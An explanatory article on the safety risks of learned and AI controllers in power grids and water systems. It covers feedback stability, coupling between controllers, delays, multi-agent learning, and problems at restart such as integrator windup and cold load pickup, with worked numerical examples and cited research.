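# Safety risks of AI controllers in power, water and other critical infrastructure

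## What AI controllers do in power, water and other infrastructure

Power grids, water works, gas networks and district heating systems depend on automatic control. Devices measure a voltage, a pressure or a tank level and adjust equipment to keep it in range. For most of these systems' history, engineers wrote the control rules by hand. An AI controller is a program that gets its control rule from training, on recorded data or in simulation, and sets physical equipment either directly or through an operator. Researchers have proposed AI controllers for batteries, pumps, solar installations and whole microgrids (local groups of generators and loads that can run connected to the main grid or alone, as an island). The safety concern here, which is narrower than sabotage or cyberattack, is that a controller that works well by itself may behave in ways nobody calculated once it shares wires and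 pipes with other controllers, or when equipment comes back into service after an outage.

### A feedback loop

A rooftop solar inverter is an electronic device that connects solar panels to the alternating-current grid. At midday, the panels along a long rural line can produce more power than the houses use, raising the voltage at an inverter near the end of the line to, for example, 1.05 per unit, or 5% above its nominal value. The inverter measures this and starts to absorb reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy and that can raise or lower the local voltage. The voltage falls, and the inverter measures the new value and adjusts again. This repeating cycle of measurement and action is a feedback loop.

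Whether a controller settles depends on both its rule and the network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inverter absorbs reactive power in proportion to how far the last measured voltage exceeded 1.00, and that on this line doing so lowers the voltage by half that excess. The first reading is 1.05, so the voltage drops by 0.025, to 1.025. The next reading shows a smaller excess, so the inverter absorbs less and the voltage rises to 1.0375. It then moves to about 1.031, then 1.034, and settles near 1.033. On a weaker line, where the same reactive power shifts the voltage twice as far, the voltage drops from 1.05 to 1.00. The inverter then measures no excess and stops absorbing, the voltage returns to 1.05, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Real inverters move towards their target gradually, which makes this less likely.

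### Layers and timescales

Large systems contain thousands of such loops, which engineers arrange in layers by speed. The slower layers hand targets down to the faster ones.

| Layer | Typical timescale | Power example | Water example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | A relay opens a breaker when a short circuit sends a surge of current down a line | A relay cuts off a pump motor when its winding short-circuits |
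| Local regulation | Seconds | An inverter adjusts its reactive power to hold the voltage | A variable-speed pump changes speed to hold the pressure in a main |
| Supervisory control | Minutes | A control centre adjusts the output of generators as demand drifts | A control-room program starts a second pump when a tank runs low |
| Scheduling | Hours | A grid operator decides which power stations will run tomorrow | A utility plans to fill its tanks overnight, when electricity is cheap |

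The timescales are rules of thumb. For example, the innermost loop of an inverter, which controls its current, runs in milliseconds even though its job is regulation. The separation is still useful to designers because someone writing a supervisory program that acts every five minutes can assume that the voltage regulators below it have already settled, and can leave their second-by-second behaviour out of the model. This assumption is usually sound, but a new, faster device can invalidate it without anyone noticing.

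### What makes a controller a learned one

The inverter's rule above fits on one line, and an engineer can check it by reading it. Model predictive control instead optimises with a physical model. A computer uses the network's equations to calculate the cheapest sequence of actions over the coming hours that stays within all limits, carries out the first action, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. The resulting behaviour can be complicated, but engineers can inspect the equations and the limits.

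A learned controller follows a policy, a rule that maps what it measures to what it does. The policy is typically a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many parameters that a training program has adjusted until the outputs scored well. Some policies combine a neural network with physical equations. If someone leaves a pipe out of an optimiser's equations, a colleague can find the omission by reading them. A neural network's parameters can't be checked this way, so the colleague has to examine the data or simulator used to train it.

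*Microgrids R&D Strategic Plan* (Jhala, Arnold and colleagues, 2026), a draft that ten researchers at US national laboratories wrote for the Department of Energy, counts it as an advantage that learned controllers can adapt to changing conditions without a perfect real-time model of the microgrid. Where training takes place in simulation, however, the controller still depends on the model used to train it, and any errors in that model are harder to see than if the controller used the model while running.

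Reinforcement learning (RL), the control method discussed most in the draft, trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical score. For example, a policy might run the pumps that fill a water tank. At each step it receives the *state*, which is the tank level, the hour and the electricity price, and chooses an *action*, which is which pumps to run. A simulator computes what happens next and returns a *reward*, such as the negative of the electricity bill, minus a large penalty if the tank falls below the reserve for firefighting. The training program then adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards a little less weight. After many simulated days, the policy may well fill the tank at night and pump little during the afternoon, when electricity is expensive, although no one programmed that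 rule.

Jhala and colleagues explain that RL algorithms act at random during part of their training, which lets them discover good strategies but sometimes produces "a terrible decision" with economic or safety consequences. They conclude that training cannot, or should not, take place on networks that serve customers. It should take place in a simulator or a digital twin (a detailed simulation of one particular installation), and the simulator has to represent every aspect of the microgrid that is relevant to the task for the program to learn correctly. This last condition is more important than its place in the draft suggests, because somebody has to decide in advance which aspects are relevant.

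### Degrees of authority

The damage a bad output can do depends on how much authority the program has. A program with little authority makes recommendations, such as opening a switch, and an operator decides whether to follow them. A program with more authority chooses setpoints, the target values that conventional regulators maintain, and ordinary software rejects any setpoint outside a range that engineers fixed beforehand. A program with full authority controls the equipment directly in a closed loop. Its output changes the system, and its next measurement reflects that change, without a person approving each step.

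In practice these arrangements overlap. A program that sends out a new setpoint every minute without human approval also closes a control loop, though a slower one that acts through a conventional regulator. Limits on setpoints offer only partial protection, because they usually restrict each value but not the sequence of values. If the permitted pressure in a water main runs from 3 to 5 bar, a program can swing the target from one end to the other every minute without breaking the limit. A program that only gives advice can also come close to controlling the system, because an operator who approves every recommendation does little more than delay it. Jhala and colleagues list over-reliance on recommendations among the ways operators may misuse AI tools.

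### Where AI is in use in 2026

Grid companies today use AI mostly for planning and forecasting, rather than to control equipment. *AI for the Grid*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, 54% for grid development, and 23% in daily operations such as load forecasting. A load forecast doesn't move equipment by itself, so the share of operators that let a learned program change any settings is presumably well below 23%. The operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software in an advisory role. CSIS says the tools are still at the pilot stage in the United States.

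Operators' own publications are consistent with this. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning in real-time operations as decision support that gives its staff insights and recommendations at critical moments (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, reported on its own trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and concluded that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". More recently, the IEA found in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy sector was still not taking full advantage of AI. The energy companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier, and fragmented data and concerns about privacy and cybersecurity also held them back.

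AI control of the faster layers is still mostly at the research stage. Jhala and colleagues write that AI is "increasingly being explored" for microgrid control, including voltage and frequency regulation, generator dispatch and the switch to island operation. They also state that AI energy management has already shown cost and resilience advantages over conventional controls, but they cite no trial for it at that point. Their timetable is more cautious, with the Department of Energy bringing these capabilities to roughly technology readiness level 6, a prototype that works in a realistic setting, by 2031 and larger pilots following after that. The draft is partly a case for public funding, which gives them a reason both to stress the technology's promise and to call it immature. Operators also describe it as immature in their own accounts.

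In power system protection, an AI's authority matters as well as the layer it works in. Jhala and colleagues describe two ways of using AI in protection. A program can calculate better settings for conventional relays, which then operate as before, or it can replace the relay's logic and decide which breakers to open. Engineers would have to test these very differently. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, by the specialist relay committee PES PSRC, lists among emerging applications a neural network that detects high-impedance faults. One such fault is a fallen line on dry ground, which draws too little current for an ordinary relay to detect. The network's detection could trigger an alarm or open a breaker, and the network is an AI controller with direct authority only if it opens the breaker.

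Language models are also being developed for control rooms, at least as research projects. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has one called eGridGPT, short for Electric Grid Generative Pretrained Transformer. An assistant that answers in text affects the grid only if a person acts on the answer or an engineer connects the output to a control system. Operators have said they prefer advisory software, so most such assistants are probably advisory today, but this inference is not based on a survey of control rooms.

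These accounts all concern electricity. Water utilities have the same layers and could give a learned program the same degrees of authority, but the adoption figures for grids do not apply to them.

### Coupling and the sim-to-real gap

Two devices or networks are coupled when the action of one changes what the other measures or can do. Two inverters on the same line are coupled through their shared voltage. When one absorbs reactive power, the voltage drops, and the other measures the drop and responds. Water and power networks are also coupled, because water pumps need electricity and many power stations need water for cooling. A problem in either network can therefore disrupt the other, which can in turn affect the first.

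Designers know about much of this coupling and include it in their models. Unmodelled coupling exists in the real system but is missing from the model used to design, train or test the controller. For example, a battery controller might learn its policy in a simulator where demand drifts over minutes, and two years later an AI data centre might connect to the same substation. The IEA reports that the server load in such centres swings repeatedly by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. The battery controller would then receive measurements unlike anything in its training, and its reactions would affect the voltage at the data centre, where other automatic equipment would respond in turn. This could happen even if each device worked exactly as its maker intended. Jhala and colleagues expect a related problem in conventional equipment. They write that engineers will need to calibrate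 the control loops of generators, large fluctuating loads and grid-forming inverters (those that set the local voltage and frequency themselves) to avoid oscillations over wide areas.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the real system. One cause is unmodelled coupling, where the simulation leaves out a real connection. Noisy sensors, communication delays and wrong values for cable resistance also contribute. These are easier to deal with, because trainers can vary such values at random from run to run until the policy copes with the whole range. Trainers cannot do this for a missing connection until someone thinks to include it in the simulation.

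Building everything into the simulator is impractical because detail takes too much computing time. According to Jhala and colleagues, a sub-second simulation of a small network with about 30 connection points can already involve more than 700 variables, and for larger networks several hours of computing may yield only a few seconds of simulated behaviour. RL commonly needs many thousands of runs. Trainers therefore simplify, and one remedy in the draft is to let AI approximate the parts of the physics that are hardest to compute. A policy trained on such an approximation inherits its errors, which are likely to be worst in conditions that were rare in the approximation's own training data. Restarting after a blackout or reconnecting an island to the main grid is likely to be one of these conditions, because it happens rarely, many devices act at once, and the network may be in a configuration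 that no one simulated.

The practical questions are therefore what could go wrong when such a controller is used on a system that its model did not include, and how anyone could find out beforehand.

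## Why controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together

An inverter that is stable alone on a line may become unstable when a second inverter connects at the same point, even if the two are identical and neither has a fault.

### Two inverters at one node

Take a node, meaning a point on the network where equipment connects, with two inverters. Let v be the deviation of the voltage from nominal, in percent, and let q₁ and q₂ be the reactive power that the inverters supply (negative when they absorb it). Then

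v = x(q₁ + q₂) + d

where x is how far one unit of reactive power moves the voltage, and d is a disturbance, the deviation that sunshine and demand would cause if neither inverter responded. At each step, each inverter measures v and sets its output to −k times that reading. The numbers are invented: x = 0.3 and k = 2.

With one inverter connected, k times x is 0.6, so the next voltage is −0.6v + d. The voltage stays the same from one step to the next only at its equilibrium, d/1.6. Each step multiplies any deviation from equilibrium by −0.6, so the deviation changes sign and shrinks until it dies out. The size of this multiplier, 0.6, is the loop gain, the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks on one trip round the feedback loop.

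With both inverters connected, each responds in full to the same reading. Together they push the voltage twice as far as either would alone, and the multiplier becomes −1.2.

| Step | Distance from equilibrium, one inverter (%) | Distance from equilibrium, two inverters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 2.07 |
| 5 | −0.08 | −2.49 |
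| 10 | 0.01 | 6.19 |

The growth stops when the inverters reach their limits. Suppose each can supply or absorb at most 12 units, and d is zero. After the tenth step, both inverters alternate between supplying and absorbing the full 12 units, and the voltage alternates between 7.2% above and 7.2% below nominal for as long as they stay connected.

Each inverter would pass a test by itself. It would also pass in a simulation that includes both but holds the other's output constant, because a constant q₂ only adds to d and leaves the multiplier at −0.6. This is the simplest form of unmodelled coupling. Even a simulation in which both respond can miss the problem if it updates them in turn, so that one measures the voltage after the other has acted. With these numbers, the error then shrinks by about 40% per round on average, and the pair looks stable. Inverters from different makers don't share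 a clock, so a careful test would try both simultaneous updates and updates in turn.

There is also no generally safe value of k. With k = 1, three inverters at this node have a loop gain of 0.9 and settle. Adding a fourth raises the loop gain to 1.2 and destabilises them all, even if its installer follows the manual exactly.

### Many nodes

Inverters are usually spread along a network and affect each other to different degrees. The single number x then becomes a matrix X, whose entry in row i and column j is how far one unit of reactive power at node j moves the voltage at node i. The equation keeps its form:

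v = Xq + d

where v, q and d are now lists with one entry per node. Zhou, Farivar and colleagues (2018), in *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*, worked out these entries for a network that branches outwards from a substation like a tree. Each entry is the total reactance (the property of a line through which reactive power shifts the voltage) of the stretch that the two nodes' routes to the substation have in common. Two houses at the end of the same street share almost their whole route, so their inverters behave nearly as if they were at one node. Inverters on separate lines out of the substation share nothing and, in this model, don't affect each other.

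If all the inverters use the same k, each step multiplies the list of errors by −kX. This normally changes the pattern of errors along the line as well as their size. Some patterns, called eigenvectors, keep their shape and only grow or shrink, and the factor for each is its eigenvalue. The errors die out when

k · λmax(X) < 1

where λmax(X) is the largest eigenvalue. In the two-inverter example all four entries of X are 0.3, and the largest eigenvalue is 0.6, for the pattern in which both errors rise and fall together. Multiplying by k = 2 gives the loop gain of 1.2 again. Now move the inverters apart, so that each still shifts its own voltage by 0.3 but shifts the other's by only 0.1. The largest eigenvalue falls to 0.4 and the loop gain to 0.8, so the pair settles. It stops settling once the shared part reaches 0.2.

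Farivar, Chen and Low presented early results on this feedback model in 2013. The 2018 paper, which all three co-wrote, covers control curves of almost any shape, provided that they never slope the wrong way and that k stands for the steepest slope. It also offers a simpler test that needs no eigenvalues. For each node, the test adds up how far the voltage would move if every inverter supplied one more unit. If the largest of these sums, multiplied by the steepest slope, is below 1, the network settles. The test is conservative, and a utility could run it in a spreadsheet.

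The proofs use a simplified model of power flow that ignores line losses, which introduces an error of around 1%. To see whether this mattered, Zhou and colleagues ran the full equations on a model of a Southern California Edison line with five solar plants. The voltages settled for slopes up to 26 and oscillated for steeper ones, so the simplification does not cause the instability.

Zhu and Liu (2015), in *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power*, reached the same eigenvalue condition by another route. They expected it to be harder to meet in large networks, because the matrix X becomes less favourable as a network grows or its main line gets longer. On an idealised line of identical segments with an inverter at the end of each, for example, the largest eigenvalue is about 12 times the reactance of one segment for five inverters, 45 times for ten and 170 times for twenty.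 Doubling the line therefore cuts the permissible slope to just over a quarter of its previous value, because there are twice as many inverters and each moves the voltage further on average.

Zhang, Domínguez-García and Tse (2013), in *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks*, proved a more general version of this. They found that longer and more heavily loaded networks are inherently harder to control when each device has only its own voltage reading. Zhu and Liu also simulated a 12-kilovolt line with 16 nodes under the proportional rule, which engineers call droop control. The network kept jumping between two operating points, much as the two inverters in the example do once they hit their limits.

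### The slope of a learned policy

In a neural policy, the local slope takes the place of k. This slope is how much the output changes for a small change in the measured voltage, and it can be different at every voltage, so the policy has no single k.

Suppose both inverters at the shared node run a policy whose slope is 1 near nominal voltage and 2 above 1.04 per unit. On a cloudy day, the loop gain is 0.6 and the voltage settles. On a bright day with little demand, the equilibrium may lie above 1.04, where the loop gain is 1.2 and the voltage oscillates. Tests at ordinary voltages would not reveal this instability. If the policy also takes the time of day or the electricity price as an input, the slope can depend on those too, which increases the number of conditions to test.

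Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, trained such policies on a simulated 33-node network. At each step, their inverters add a correction to the previous output instead of computing a new one from scratch. The multiplier is then 1 minus the loop gain, so the loop gain can go up to 2 before errors grow. The policies they trained without a limit on the slope still produced large, unstable oscillations. These policies had a low cost at the end of training, so a good training score can't replace a stability check. Cui and colleagues remark that one might hope a low-cost policy would also be stable, since an unstable one ought to run up high costs.

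Policies built to keep the slope within the limit at every voltage did settle. A more recent paper, *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), relaxes a related requirement so that the controllers on a network only have to meet it collectively. This allows more varied policies, but a utility that replaced one controller would presumably have to check the whole set again.

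### Loops that run through different systems

The eigenvalue condition requires detailed knowledge of the network. For coupling between, say, a power network and a water network, nobody may have a joint model from which to calculate X. The small-gain condition is a cruder test that needs only one number for each system. The gain γ of a system is the largest possible ratio between the size of its response and the size of whatever caused it. If system A acts on system B and B acts back on A, the condition is

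γ_A · γ_B < 1

In words, a deviation must shrink each time it travels round the loop. A disturbance of size d then causes a total deviation of at most d + gd + g²d + … = d/(1 − g), where g is the product of the two gains, so a limited disturbance can have only a limited effect.

In another example, again with invented numbers, a 1% drop in voltage slightly slows the pumps at a water works. An AI controller that regulates the water pressure responds by starting more pumps, which raises the power demand by 4% and lowers the local voltage by another 0.2%. The product of the gains is 0.2, and the original 1% drop ends up as 1.25%. On a weaker supply, where the same extra demand lowers the voltage by 0.8%, the product is 0.8 and the drop ends up as 5%. If the product reached 1, each drop would cause another at least as large, until the pumps hit a limit or a protection relay disconnected them.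 The voltage would keep falling rather than oscillate, because the water controller's response adds to the original drop.

*Network-Cognizant Voltage Droop Control for Distribution Grids* (2017) applies a condition of this kind to inverters. The matrix G holds the controllers' gains, and the matrix H holds the network's sensitivities. If the norm of their product (the most it can magnify a set of deviations) is below 1, the voltages stay within bounds as long as the uncontrolled changes in power also stay within bounds.

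The small-gain condition is cautious because it doesn't depend on the direction or timing of a response. The inverters that Cui and colleagues simulated keep adding to their output while an error lasts, so only their capacity limits their response to a constant error. A controller like this fails the condition even when the loop is stable, so a failure shows only that the loop needs closer analysis. Passing is good evidence of safety if the gains are right, but a neural policy's gain is hard to establish because it depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the range of inputs.

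### Delay

The examples so far assume that a controller acts on a fresh measurement. Suppose instead that it corrects the voltage continuously but works from a reading that is T seconds old:

dv/dt = −K · v(t − T)

Here K is how strongly the controller corrects the error. With no delay and K = 1 per second, about 63% of the error disappears in the first second, and the rest decays smoothly. With a delay of T seconds, a controller with a large enough K overshoots, because it keeps correcting for T seconds after the error reaches zero.

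The loop is stable only if KT is below π/2, or about 1.57. At this limit, the voltage swings as cos(ωt) and neither grows nor shrinks. Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), and sin(ωt) is the same cosine wave a quarter of a cycle later. The equation therefore holds exactly when ω equals K and the delay T is a quarter of a cycle, which gives T = π/(2K). With K = 1 per second, a delay of 1 second causes some overshoot, but the voltage settles. With a delay of 2 seconds, each swing lasts about 7.5 seconds and is nearly twice as large as the one before.

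Coupling uses up this margin quickly. If two controllers with K = 1 per second and a delay of 1 second act on the same voltage, their corrections add up to K = 2 per second, so KT = 2. The pair is unstable, although each controller alone has a comfortable margin.

Delays in voltage control can be much longer than this. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2024) write in *Reinforcement Learning Based Robust Volt/Var Control in Active Distribution Networks* that delays can reach 30 seconds in decentralised schemes, where regional controllers each manage a group of inverters. This includes the time to send measurements to the controller, compute a decision, send it to the inverters and wait for them to respond. The delay also varies unpredictably. In the simple model above, a 30-second delay would limit the combined K of all the controllers acting on a voltage to about 0.05 per second, so together they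 could correct only about 5% of the error each second. An inverter that reads the voltage at its own terminals avoids most of the delay, but it has no information about the rest of the network.

Cheng and colleagues focus mainly on accuracy, because a command based on an old measurement may no longer suit the network by the time it takes effect. They train their policies on forecasts for several possible delays. A policy trained without delays might well be too aggressive for the real network.

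### Controllers that learn at the same time

Controllers can also affect each other through training. Most RL methods assume that the system behaves the same way throughout training. That assumption fails if another controller on the same network is also learning. An inverter at the shared node may find that k = 2 works well if it trains while the other is idle. If the other then learns the same rule, k = 2 no longer works for either of them, and each has to adapt while the other is changing. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025), a survey of safe RL for power systems, has a chapter on the safety of several learners at once.

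Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) studied one of the simplest settings in which this can happen in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*. Several controllers act on one linear system, and each has its own cost, which grows with the square of the deviations and of its own effort. Each controller repeatedly makes small changes to its rule that lower its own cost, a method called policy gradient. They would naturally stop at a Nash equilibrium, a set of rules from which no controller can do better by changing its own rule alone. A single learner on such a system does find its best rule. With several learners, Mazumdar and colleagues proved that in some systems they will almost certainly miss the equilibrium, even if they start very close to it. They also proved that the learning could not settle at any other point.

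In a sample of random systems with two controllers, 1,000 for each choice of the other parameters, between 0% and 25% had an equilibrium that the learners would avoid, depending on those parameters. When the learning was run in two of these systems, the controllers' rules moved away from the equilibrium and into a lasting cycle both times. Smaller learning steps are the usual remedy for oscillation in training, but cycles of this kind can occur however small the steps are.

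The costs in both runs remained finite, which here means the physical system stayed stable. But the control rules kept cycling as the controllers learned, so an engineer who tested the pair one day would be testing different rules from those in use a month later.

It is unclear how far this applies to real networks, because the systems were tiny, with two state variables, and the random draws didn't represent any actual grid. Whether cycles appear also depends largely on the controllers' goals. If all the controllers minimise the same objective, small enough adjustments by each of them lower it, so nothing drives a cycle. Controllers with exactly opposite goals can also converge, as *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves for two controllers that take turns to update. The cycles appear when goals overlap only in part. Examples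 are a battery owner who wants revenue and a utility that wants a steady voltage or, on a larger scale, thousands of household AI programs that respond to one electricity price.

Cui and colleagues offer some reassuring evidence. Each of their inverters learned from its own voltage alone while its neighbours were also learning, and training still converged well. They remarked on this result but left a rigorous comparison with centralised training to later work. Training may have gone smoothly because the inverters all had much the same goal of keeping voltage close to nominal with little effort.

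An operator can avoid simultaneous learning on a live network by freezing each policy before installing it. Non-stationarity can still arise when several policies train together in one simulator, or when different owners periodically retrain their policies on new data from the network. Each retrained policy changes the system that produced the others' data.

### When coupling helps

Coupling often makes a network steadier. At the shared node with k = 0.5, one inverter reduces a lasting disturbance to 87% of its original size, and two reduce it to 77% with a combined loop gain of only 0.3. Additional controllers generally help when their responses oppose the error, arrive soon enough, and don't add up to too large a correction.

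In droop control, a steeper slope brings the equilibrium closer to nominal voltage but can prevent the network from reaching it. Zhou and colleagues raised the slope from 1 to 200 in their model of the Californian line and calculated the equilibrium for each value. The equilibrium kept getting closer to nominal voltage, but beyond a slope of 26 the network never reached it. The two inverters with k = 2 have the same problem. Their equilibrium, d/2.2, is closer to nominal than the d/1.6 that one inverter achieves, but the voltage moves away from that equilibrium.

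A more gradual response removes much of this conflict. An inverter can move only part of the way from its current output to the one the droop rule prescribes, by a weight w between 0 and 1. The equilibrium stays the same, and the multiplier becomes 1 − w − w times the loop gain. With w = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.2 for one inverter and −0.1 for two, so adding the second inverter makes the voltage settle faster. Zhou and colleagues proved that this control is stable for any weight below 2/(1 + λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of slopes times X (the loop gain, in this example). On the Californian line, it settled with a slope of 27, at which the direct version had oscillated. A weight of 0.3 also stabilised the 16-node line that Zhu and Liu simulated, though they found that small weights slow the response.

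The permissible weight still depends on what else is connected. At the shared node, a weight of 0.5 works for up to four inverters with k = 2. With five, the multiplier is exactly −1 and the oscillation no longer dies out, so the utility would have to lower the weight on all of them before connecting the fifth.

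## What happens when controllers and networks restart or reconnect

The stability conditions above apply to controllers already running on a live network near its normal state. After an outage, controllers resume with whatever values their memory holds, tanks and buildings are far from their usual condition, and equipment returns in stages. Engineers have known about most of the resulting problems for decades and have standard remedies, but some of those remedies are hard to apply to a neural network.

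### Errors that accumulate during an outage

The proportional rule in the earlier examples always leaves a small error. Most industrial controllers remove it with an integral term, a running total of the error that keeps changing the output until the error is gone. When the equipment is disconnected, the output no longer affects the measurement, so the error persists and the total keeps growing.

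A controller that keeps adding up its measured error while disconnected can command the wrong output when it reconnects, a problem engineers call windup. For example, if a controller with an integral gain of 0.1 per second measures a voltage error of 0.02 per unit for 600 seconds while disconnected, its integral term reaches 0.1 × 0.02 × 600 = 1.2 per unit. On reconnection, it commands 120% of the equipment's rated output, whatever the network needs. The integral term shrinks only while the error has the opposite sign, so the voltage has to overshoot first. An overshoot of 0.05 per unit would take four minutes to cancel the accumulated term.

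The simplest form of anti-windup stops the total from growing once the output reaches a limit, as in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). This helps a controller in service but does little for a disconnected one. With a limit of 1.0 per unit, the total stops growing after 500 seconds, and the equipment still returns at full output. *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators* (2022) uses a more flexible form, which feeds the difference between the applied and the demanded output back into the total. In simplified notation, the total I changes at the rate

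dI/dt = 0.1 · e + c · (applied output − demanded output)

where e is the error and c is the strength of the correction. Disconnected equipment applies nothing, so with c = 0.5 per second the demand from the integral term settles at 0.004 per unit instead of 1.2. For this to work, the controller needs a signal that its output isn't reaching the network.

Bumpless transfer solves the same problem when one controller takes over from another. The incoming controller adjusts its internal values so that its first output equals the one the equipment is already receiving. Handovers to learned policies can work on demanding hardware. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an RL policy took over control of the plasma's vertical position in an experimental fusion machine, where any uncorrected displacement grows exponentially.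 The policy kept the plasma stable while it was in control in more than ten experiments, typically with an average error of 1 to 5 millimetres. But these handovers took place during operation, so they are little evidence of how a learned policy would handle a start after an outage.

Learned controllers can hold accumulated errors in several places. Xing and colleagues added an integral term outside their policy to correct for differences between the simulator and the machine, and ordinary anti-windup can handle a term like that. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) instead made the integral one of the policy's inputs. A wound-up integral would then give the neural network a larger value than any in its training data, with unpredictable effects. Recurrent networks are even harder to protect from windup, because they carry many internal numbers from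 one step to the next and an engineer usually can't tell which of these, if any, acts as a running total. Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration*, use recurrent policies to restore power distribution networks after outages.

A policy without internal memory may still take a history of recent measurements as input, such as the last ten one-minute voltage readings. After a two-hour outage, this history may contain nine readings from before the outage and one from after it, which looks like a sudden jump. Filling the gaps with zeros makes the data look like a voltage collapse. A safer procedure is to clear the history and run the policy in shadow mode, on live measurements but without applying its outputs, until the history is full. Another controller has to run the equipment for those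 ten minutes, and the policy will not have been trained on a cleared history unless its training episodes also began with one.

Training can cause a kind of windup too. According to *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), a policy's average action can drift well past the equipment's limit, because actions beyond the limit have the same effect as an action at the limit. Such a policy might stay at full output long after conditions have changed.

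*Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) used RL to tune the strength of the anti-windup correction. Stronger settings made the loop recover faster. The learner could adjust this strength only when the output hit its limit, so the training had to include target changes large enough to cause that. In about one episode in ten, the target jumped to twice its usual height. Similarly, a policy can't learn to handle restarts if its training never includes one.

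### Starting far from normal

The region of attraction of a controlled system is the set of starting states from which it returns to its target. The equipment limits how large this region can be. Suppose a deviation grows each second by half its own size, and the controller can push back by at most 1 unit per second. The controller can correct a deviation of 1.5, which grows by 0.75 per second, but no control rule using this equipment can correct a deviation of 2.5, which grows by 1.25 per second. The largest possible region therefore runs from −2 to 2. A learned policy may have a smaller region, because training shapes its outputs only in the states visited during training and in similar states.

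RL episodes usually begin near normal operation, where the policy will spend most of its time. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a policy this way on a standard laboratory problem, balancing a pendulum upright on a motor-driven cart. Each training episode began with the pendulum within 0.08 radians (about 5°) of upright. On the real equipment, the policy recovered from taps of up to about 14°. However, a pendulum at rest hangs 180° from upright, and Xu and Tran trained a separate policy to swing it up.

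The first swing-up policy succeeded in simulation but broke the real cart in about two seconds. It switched the motor between −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds, which made the cart slip and damaged a plastic wheel. For later versions, Xu and Tran smoothed the policy's output with a filter and varied the physical parameters during training. The new policy swung the pendulum close enough to upright for the balancing policy to take over in all their experiments. Controllers often use strong, rapid actions when starting from rest, so simulator errors are likely to do the most damage then.

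A utility could have engineers write a start-up procedure that brings the network close to normal before the AI controller takes over. Someone would then have to determine how close to normal the network must be for the controller to work safely. A pump policy trained with its tank between 40% and 90% full may behave sensibly at 30% but badly when the tank is empty. Testing every combination of starting conditions soon becomes impractical, because ten quantities with ten possible values each give 10 billion starting states.

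### The surge in demand when power returns

A thermostat keeps an electric heater on for only part of the time. If 10,000 houses each have a 3-kilowatt heater that runs 30% of the time, about 3,000 heaters are on at any moment, drawing about 9 MW in total. Engineers call this spread of operating times diversity. During a winter outage, all the houses cool below their thermostat settings, so when power returns, up to 10,000 heaters start at once and draw up to 30 MW, a surge called cold load pickup.

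How long it lasts depends on how far the houses have cooled. *Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders* (2026) gives the indoor temperature after h hours without heating as

θ(h) = θₐ + (θ₀ − θₐ) · exp(−h/τ)

where θₐ is the outdoor temperature, θ₀ is the indoor temperature at the start and τ is the house's thermal time constant. With 20°C indoors, 0°C outdoors and a time constant of 30 hours, the house is at about 18.1°C after three hours. If the heater needs 30% of its power to hold 20°C, it has to run continuously for about 72 minutes to get back there. Thermostats in similar houses then switch off at around the same time, so demand falls well below 9 MW before diversity gradually returns.

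Planning models simplify this heavily. The crew-placement paper gives every house the same extra demand for the same number of hours, regardless of how long its outage lasted. *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids* (2025) represents the surge, which can reach several times normal demand, as a three-step staircase. *Stochastic Black Start Resource Allocation to Enable Dynamic Formation of Networked Microgrids* (2025) also uses a staircase for the surge's decline, which it says can take minutes to hours.

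The standard remedy is to reconnect customers in blocks. Suppose the supply can carry 15 MW and the utility divides the houses into five blocks of 2,000. Each block draws 6 MW when cold and 1.8 MW once diversity has returned. The utility can reconnect two blocks at first, for 12 MW, and then the others one at a time, with peaks of 9.6, 11.4 and 13.2 MW. It has to wait more than an hour between steps, so the last block has the coldest houses and the longest surge. A program that used normal demand would calculate a total of 9 MW and reconnect all five blocks at once.

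### Devices that return in step

Shared software can also make loads switch on together, even in warm weather. If 10,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each wait exactly five minutes after power returns, they add 70 MW to the network in the same second. Identical learned policies could do this without a timer, because they produce the same action when they receive the same price, clock time and grid frequency. A cloud service outage could have a similar effect, because thousands of controllers would lose and regain their connection together. Conventional equipment has already caused grid disturbances by responding in unison.

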